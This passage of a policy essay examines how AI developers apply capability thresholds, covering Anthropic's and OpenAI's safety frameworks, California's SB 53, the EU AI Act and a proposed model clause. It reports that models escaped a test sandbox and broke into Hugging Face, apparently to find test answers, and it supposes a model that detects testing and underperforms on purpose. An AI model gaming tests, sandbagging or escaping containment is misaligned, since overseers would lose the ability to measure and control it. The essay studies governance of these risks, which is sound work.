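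No statistical method can correct for weak elicitation, though. Suppose careless testers, or a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms, lower the measured success rate from 24 to 12 per cent. A test with 500 tasks would give an interval of roughly 9 to 15 per cent, well below the threshold. The developer could follow its registered plan exactly and still report with high confidence that a dangerous model was safe.

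## Have AI developers steered their assessments around their own thresholds?

AI developers usually test their own models, interpret the results and decide whether to apply their own safeguards, so they have many chances to reach a convenient answer. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that gives attackers "meaningful" help. Its tests are inconclusive, and it releases the model without those safeguards. If it read "meaningful" narrowly to avoid the expense, that is creative compliance. But its staff may honestly not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Or the company may have openly revised its promise by publishing a higher threshold before the release.

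In each case, the public sees a model without the safeguards. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would want to know what the staff believed, when the company changed or explained its wording, and how it settled other doubtful cases, since a company that is honestly unsure should sometimes conclude that the safeguards are required.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company released in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a rare inside account of how thresholds affect the people who have to apply them.

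Anthropic staff generally understood the old policy to mean that a model crossing the next thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction or automated AI research, would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as disruptive. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years.

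Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky thought it would also have done the public little good, because some competitors would have treated a pause as an opportunity. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. But he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

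Companies seldom admit to this kind of pressure, which makes the account more credible. Karnofsky was also using it to argue for the new policy, though, so he had some reason to emphasise the pressure. He judged the decisions reasonable, but he advised on the policy and might not have noticed if the pressure had influenced him. The tax preparers who interpreted evidence more generously under a stricter standard may have been sincere too.

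Pressure can change a decision without anyone lying. Let *p* be the chance, in the staff's honest opinion, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let *C* be the cost to the company of declaring that it has, and *L* the company's loss if the model has crossed the threshold and it fails to say so. A company that considers only these costs will make the declaration if:

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose *L* is $500 million. If declaring means adding safeguards that cost $50 million, the company will declare whenever the chance is above 10 per cent. If it means a pause that costs $400 million, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Staff who think the chance is 50 per cent would recommend the safeguards in the first case but not the pause in the second.

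Karnofsky also worried about creative compliance within Anthropic. He wrote that when a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people implementing it, they may work hard to satisfy its letter instead of its spirit. Even sincere staff can disagree about what a safeguard requires. Some at Anthropic thought its security standard required even skilled employees with authorised access to a model to be unable to steal it. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky considered the first reading unrealistic in the time available and thought the company probably met the second without some of the measures it had worked hardest on.

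### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

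Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can't use the results to argue that the models are safe. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would be much help in making a weapon. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

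When no test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic required itself to show that its model was below the threshold, and applied the threshold's safeguards when it couldn't. This is good evidence that it did not interpret every doubt in its own favour.

These safeguards, however, were difficult but possible to put in place, so the threshold encouraged staff to do the work. Many departments had to cooperate, and some had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the new filters had blocked. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic much better at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with such weapons. By contrast, thresholds that implied a pause encouraged staff to find that no model had crossed them.

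OpenAI has made similar decisions. In the summer of 2025, it treated ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company began planning that December as though each new model could reach High for hacking as well. Its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months.

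GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company used three tests, each with its own threshold, and passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous version.

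The model scored 90 per cent on a test of how consistently it can break into websites, compared with 87 per cent for the previous version. If both models made 102 attempts (34 challenges with three tries each), the difference is only about three attempts.

OpenAI could have argued that the model was below the threshold, since the model had solved none of a harder set of multi-stage attacks from an outside laboratory, Irregular. But OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. OpenAI also counts a refusal to answer a dangerous biology question as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model can't get a low score just by refusing.

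The company accepted more disruption to its work in August 2026, when it first warned that the unreleased Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of training aimed at release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

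In November, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached in July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is often critical of OpenAI's safety work, praised the company in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) for admitting this "rather than dodging".

These cases make it hard to believe that either company simply denies whatever is inconvenient. But they aren't a fair sample of the companies' decisions, since a company has good reason to publicise its caution and outsiders hear less about close calls that went the other way. And OpenAI declared Astra Critical but still released it, with extra protections, less than four weeks after the company's first warning. The declaration burdened OpenAI, but much less than a long pause would have.

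### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Despite OpenAI's caution about GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called The Midas Project complained that the company had rated the model High for hacking but released it without some of the safeguards its framework calls for. The complaint concerned safeguards against a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

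OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

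OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the safeguards' purpose. A model that cannot stay on task for long is less likely to carry out a long plan against its developer, however good it is at hacking. But OpenAI clarified this only when it released the model that the stricter reading would have affected. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

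OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently for the two abilities. It applied the hacking safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was High. It left out the other safeguards because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, according to tests and its own experts' judgement. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and its tests were only proxies.

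In its system card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve and still be below a threshold, and the experts may have been right that this one was. But if OpenAI had used the same approach as it did for hacking, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before leaving out the safeguards. Proxy tests probably could not have done that.

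The public evidence doesn't settle whether this was creative compliance. OpenAI did at least disclose its interpretation. The most important question is whether its staff had understood the framework this way before they knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would perform. Dated internal documents could show that, as they did in Apple's case.

### A promise with legal force

The dispute mattered more because California's Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers follow their published frameworks, had taken effect in January 2026. The frameworks must address catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars. The state's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex.

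A phrase like "in conjunction with" could therefore determine whether a company has broken the law. This legal risk increases *L*, the company's loss from wrongly failing to apply a safeguard, but only if someone can prove that the framework required it. A developer that promised to act on its overall judgement can almost always defend inaction, but it would find that hard if it had promised to act at a score of 20 per cent and the model scored 25.

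The law also lets developers change their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low bar, because a company can choose its own plan and revise it as long as it is honest and follows the current version. OpenAI could therefore have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a clearer condition before the release. The revision might have weakened the safeguards, but critics could have judged the new text on its merits instead of arguing about what the old one meant.

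Even a penalty of several million dollars might not persuade a developer to delay a model. If each week of delay cost $50 million, a developer that broke its framework to avoid a two-week delay would save $100 million, far more than a $5 million fine. The damage to its reputation could matter more than the fine, especially if customers or other regulators began to doubt its later assessments.

Another dispute was about an incident that the law didn't require OpenAI to report. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their safety filters switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a service inside their isolated test environment to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers.

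KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes this kind of safety test. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the incident. In August it asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

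Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models had already reached the Critical level. One way to reach it is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. The models had acted without step-by-step guidance, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was new in the relevant sense.

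OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the level. In its announcement about Astra two weeks later, the company said Astra had not been involved in the incident and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not discuss the unreleased model separately. Given what that model had helped to do, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence to rule out Critical ability by the standard it was now using for Astra. It had promised to review the incident under its framework, so the delay could reflect an unfinished investigation rather than a wish to avoid the higher level.

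### Does flexibility remove the pressure?

Anthropic's February 2026 policy greatly reduced the consequences for the company of admitting that a model is dangerous. The company dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Karnofsky argues that staff will find it easier to write honestly about risk if a bad conclusion doesn't force the company to stop.

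Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund largely accept this reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their assessment for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Keeping both the promise and the clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its own model added little to the overall risk. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

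They also noticed that Anthropic had removed a threshold. Previously, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February policy kept only the much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so a model between the two levels no longer triggers a duty. Anthropic made the change openly, but for such a model the effect is the same as if the company had found a way around the old threshold.

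Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than breaking the promise quietly or rewriting it just before a release. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that only "statements of intent" remain. He quotes an Anthropic employee who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy.

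Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, although he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm commitment. A company may have a good reason to abandon a promise and still deserve less trust when it makes another.

Whether flexible wording makes assessments more honest depends on both costs in the earlier formula. Suppose the new policy reduces the cost of declaring a danger from $400 million to $50 million. If wrongly failing to declare it would still cost $500 million, the company will declare once the chance of danger exceeds 10 per cent, instead of 80. But vaguer promises also make it harder to accuse the company of breaking them. If this reduces the cost of wrongly failing to declare to $60 million, the company will wait until the chance exceeds 83 per cent. The pressure not to declare would then be about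 as strong as before, and outsiders could no longer point to a broken promise.

Karnofsky expects embarrassment to keep that loss high. He thinks the old policy got most of its force from goals that everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly endorsed, rather than from the threat of a pause. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who discussed weakening those safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. If other companies publish Risk Reports, outsiders will also be able to compare them.

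OpenAI's treatment of Astra is some evidence that companies admit more when an admission doesn't prevent a release. This supports Karnofsky, but a threshold that doesn't prevent a release does less to keep a dangerous model off the market, so more depends on the quality of the safeguards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

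Embarrassment is a deterrent only if outsiders can discover that an assessment was wrong. Under the February policy, Anthropic judged its own progress and decided what to remove from the public reports. Williams and Freund note that the policy required independent review of a report only if the model was exceptionally capable and the company had removed a significant part of the text. Anthropic said at the time that none of its models yet required one, although it was already running trials.

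## How can AI rules pair a fixed threshold with a judgement-based clause?

Tax and competition laws already pair precise thresholds with broader powers for officials. The European Union's AI Act is the fullest example of this approach in AI law.

### The European design

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues explain that this means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal question is therefore what the model can do, and the compute total is only evidence of that. The threshold mainly determines who has to prove what, as user numbers do under the Digital Markets Act.

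A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can send arguments against the presumption at the same time. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), it can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on poor data, and the model is no better than others that needed a tenth as many. The company would have a good case for escaping the extra duties, but would have to make that case itself.

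The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Apart from this presumption, the annex lists the items without weighting them, much as Montana's old speed law listed road conditions.

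The Commission can use this power only if it finds that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the most advanced models change every year. If the best models of 2028 are far ahead of those of 2025, a developer could argue that a model as capable as the best of 2025 no longer qualifies, even though it would be just as useful to someone making a weapon.

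A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model meets the conditions or poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides for itself. Without such a panel, a clause that can both exempt models above the threshold and add models below it would probably exempt more than it added. A developer whose model is above the threshold saves money by winning an exemption and will pay people to argue for one, but nobody profits in the same way from proving that a model below the threshold needs more safeguards.

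The duties attached to the threshold are open-ended. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail for companies that sign it. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers for their models, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing. They also normally have to bring in outside evaluators. The Code may explain why xAI and OpenAI promise safety margins in identical words. It makes the duties more definite, but it sets no common limit on acceptable risk because companies still choose their own tiers.

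### Keeping the number current

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It is less clear whether it should raise or lower the threshold.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, cites research finding that better training methods have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with a sixteenth as many, about 6 × 10²³. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to fall to that number. But leading developers have also been increasing their computation four- to fivefold each year. A threshold meant to cover only the leaders would have to rise by a factor of 4.5³ over the same period, to about 9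 × 10²⁶, which is nearly 1,500 times the lower threshold.

Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that moves with the frontier, and suggest setting it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This makes sense for unknown dangers, which will probably appear in the most capable models first. But it doesn't address a known danger that spreads to cheaper models, so lawmakers who take this advice need another way to cover those models.

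Under California's Senate Bill 53, officials can't use their judgement to extend the law to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, exempt one above that threshold, or change the number. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the legislature would have to make any change.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described an earlier, more flexible draft that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. By September, according to the committee, legislators had removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Opponents presumably disliked the uncertainty, but the cuts left the law with a fixed threshold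 and no flexible clause to supplement it.

The Carnegie Endowment's example of what the threshold misses is DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below it although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safeguards, than similar American models. Even the Reason Foundation, which supports the law's limited scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, thinks the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition up to date.

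New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition in a law its governor signed in July. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill. Each state's law contains its own copy of the threshold, so the definitions could diverge if one state updates its law and the others don't.

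Two recent reports broadly defend the states' approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report, explains that California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. It adds that California needs to go beyond this law, with a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

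These are good reasons to leave the duties open while people learn what works, but they don't justify a fixed definition of which models those duties cover. If AI changes too fast for detailed safety rules, it also changes too fast for a compute threshold that only a legislature can correct.

### Restrictions without a threshold

The American federal government has gone to the other extreme. In June 2026 a White House order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to a caption published with Zimmermann's article. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6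 at the government's request.

Neither company had a published threshold from which it could tell in advance that its model would be restricted. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

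Because there was no fixed threshold, developers couldn't keep a model just below it. Officials also acted within weeks, whereas the chip regulators had needed a year to replace their transfer limit. But other developers didn't know which ability had worried officials or which safeguards would have satisfied them, so they couldn't prepare. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the executive branch as too "capricious" to rely on.

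The White House and several leading companies later issued a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered. The commitment does not give outsiders a threshold to check either.

### When to move from principles to rules

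In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise governments to start with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and make the requirements more specific over time. For each of nine safety practices, including dangerous-capability tests, security and incident reporting, they consider how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it. Some requirements could be rules from the start. For example, governments can require a company to report a training run before they settle how to measure dangerous capabilities.

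The advice depends on seven assumptions: (1) people understand the risks poorly; (2) many safety practices are new; (3) developers are best placed to improve those practices; (4) developers' interests differ from the public's; (5) regulators lack expertise and information; (6) regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and (7) developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

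These assumptions are in tension, because if developers' interests differ from the public's and regulators know little, principles let developers choose the interpretation that suits them. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend principles only alongside close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' abilities. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the oversight would repeat the mistake Britain's financial regulator made with Northern Rock.

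They don't give a date for the change, but their assumptions suggest that a requirement is ready to become a rule when developers have tried several ways of meeting it, outsiders can measure which one works, and the regulator understands the results. By these criteria, governments could soon specify how to report training runs and incidents, or how many attempts a model gets in a hacking test. A pass mark for biological weapons tests looks premature, since the available tests leave Anthropic in a "zone of ambiguity".

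Several proposals since then would go further than the current laws:

- The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly.
- OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
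- A leading developer's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed, would turn the three states' laws into federal law, stop states from passing their own, and strengthen CAISI.
- Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises an official report that wants the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage and order shutdowns in an emergency.

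The last proposal would clearly move from principles towards rules, and the incoming governor has promised to work on it with the legislature from January. The federal blueprint carries a different risk, that a single outdated threshold would apply everywhere if Congress copied the states' fixed number and stopped states from changing theirs.

### Five design choices

The laws differ in what officials can do on each side of the line:

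| | Published line | Can a model above it get out? | Can officials reach a model below it? | Who can move the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes, if the developer rebuts the presumption | Yes | The Commission |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No | The legislature |
| US federal practice, 2026 | None | – | Officials can restrict any model they choose | – |

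A judgement-based clause can just add cases that the threshold misses, like Britain's anti-abuse rule for tax, or it can also exempt cases that the threshold catches, like the clause in the EU's AI Act. The second kind lets lawmakers set a lower threshold, because harmless models can be exempted. But a developer that could win an exemption with its own tests would have a reason to test badly, so the regulator should choose the evaluator.

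Britain's tax authority must wait for an independent panel's opinion before it can make a final decision to cancel a tax advantage. An AI regulator could instead decide first, and an independent panel could then have a short, fixed time to overturn the decision.

Lawmakers could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold, or they could keep it and require developers to report models somewhat below it. Suppose 20 models fall in that range, the full safety duties cost $10 million per model, and a report with test results costs $300,000. Lowering the threshold to cover all 20 would cost developers $200 million. Reporting would cost them $6 million, plus $20 million if the regulator then imposed the full duties on two of the models. The reporting option is cheaper, but it depends on the regulator noticing which models need the full duties.

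Scheduled updates keep the threshold current, but a developer partway through an expensive training run needs to know which threshold applies. The simplest answer is to apply each change only to runs that start after it takes effect.

A clause meant to prevent circumvention can introduce another threshold that companies can stay below. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. A company could have avoided this by stopping at 2.9 × 10²⁵. A broader phrase, such as "models built to work together", is harder to get around, but someone has to interpret it.

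### A model clause

A law that combined these choices might read:

1. A developer must carry out the safety duties for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. A developer must notify the regulator before training a model with more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Before release, it must send the results of the listed tests and let the regulator's evaluator examine the model.
3. The regulator may exempt a model from the safety duties if its evaluator finds that the model has none of the listed dangerous abilities.
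4. The regulator may extend the safety duties to any model if there is good evidence that it has one of those abilities. It must hear the developer first, unless waiting would risk serious harm.
5. Models that a developer and its affiliates build to work together count as one model. A model's total includes the training of any of their models that it learned to imitate.
6. The regulator must publish its reasons for each decision under paragraphs 3 and 4. An independent panel may overturn the decision within 30 days.
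7. The regulator must review the numbers and lists every year. Changes apply only to training that starts at least three months later.

The first imaginary model is above the line but harmless. It is a conversation assistant that a large company trains with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, mostly on recordings of everyday speech, and it turns out to be poor at science and programming. California's law would apply in full. Under the model clause, the duties apply at first, but the company can ask for an exemption and will probably get one. If the evaluation takes six weeks, the company can comply in the meantime or wait.

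Under the current draft, the company could win its exemption and then train the assistant on virology papers. To prevent this, paragraph 3 needs another sentence suspending the exemption whenever the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools, until the evaluator has assessed it again.

The second model is dangerous but just below the threshold, so California's law doesn't cover it. Its developer used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and unusually good biology data, and the model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen. Under the model clause, the developer has to report the model, and the evaluator finds this ability. The regulator then extends the duties, without anyone having to prove that the developer stayed below the threshold to avoid the law.

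A developer that wanted to avoid notice could instead stay below the reporting line, but cutting a run from 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁵ would set it back about a year at the recent rate of growth. Trimming a slightly larger run to just under 10²⁶ would cause a much shorter delay. Paragraph 4 still applies to the smaller model, although the regulator might learn of it only through a whistleblower, an outside researcher or an accident.

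The third developer splits its system into four models, for biology, programming, planning and writing, and adds a small program that sends each question to the right one. It trains each model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below 10²⁶, so California's law would not cover any of them if officials accepted that they were separate. Paragraph 5 adds their operations together, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the duties apply.

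Paragraph 5 will cover some innocent combinations, such as a chatbot and a speech recogniser that a company sells as a package. Because a two-way clause lets the company ask for an exemption, broad wording against splitting does less harm. The draft works less well if four unrelated companies each train one part and a fifth assembles them. The regulator would have to argue under paragraph 4 that the assembled system is itself "a model", and the fifth company's lawyers would dispute that.

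### Unpredictability, politics and weak regulators

Paragraph 4 leaves developers only a little unsure of their position. They know the listed abilities in advance, the regulator normally has to hear them before it imposes any duties, and those duties don't cover the period before its decision. However, this leniency means a developer gains by waiting to be told. If the duties cost $1 million a month and a decision takes three months, waiting saves $3 million. The law should therefore reserve its heavy penalties for failing to report a model or sending misleading results, which a developer can easily avoid doing by accident.

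A related complaint is that any fixed threshold will eventually cover companies that nobody meant to regulate. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. Yearly reviews, exemptions and a revenue test like California's would help, although a revenue test could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model.

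Political misuse is a more serious worry. A government could use paragraph 4 to punish a company that had criticised it, or paragraph 3 to reward a friendly one. Published reasons and a panel with the power to overturn decisions would make both harder, provided the government can't dismiss the panel's members at will. But leaving the clause out would not keep politics out of these decisions. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with export controls that Congress had not written for this purpose. A clause with listed grounds and a quick appeal would at least give a company a basis for challenging a decision, and lawmakers could also bar officials from using other powers for the same purpose.

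The clause also needs a regulator that can use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026 the state passed two laws to create a supply of independent auditors, but Xinhua reports that the official register does not have to exist until January 2029.

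The amount of work is manageable. Suppose the regulator receives 60 reports a year, and each takes one person two weeks. It also considers extending the duties to three of the reported models, at six months of work each, and handles ten requests for exemption, at four months each. That is 88 months of work, or between seven and eight full-time staff. Recruiting these people will be harder than funding their posts, since anyone who can test a leading model for dangerous abilities can also get a job at the company that built it.

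If the regulator can't hire them, paragraphs 3 and 4 will have little effect, and the second imaginary model may reach the public without the safeguards. Developers will still have to carry out the duties that apply above 10²⁶ operations, because those duties don't depend on a decision by the regulator. If the law had only judgement-based clauses, an understaffed regulator would have no automatic duties to rely on.
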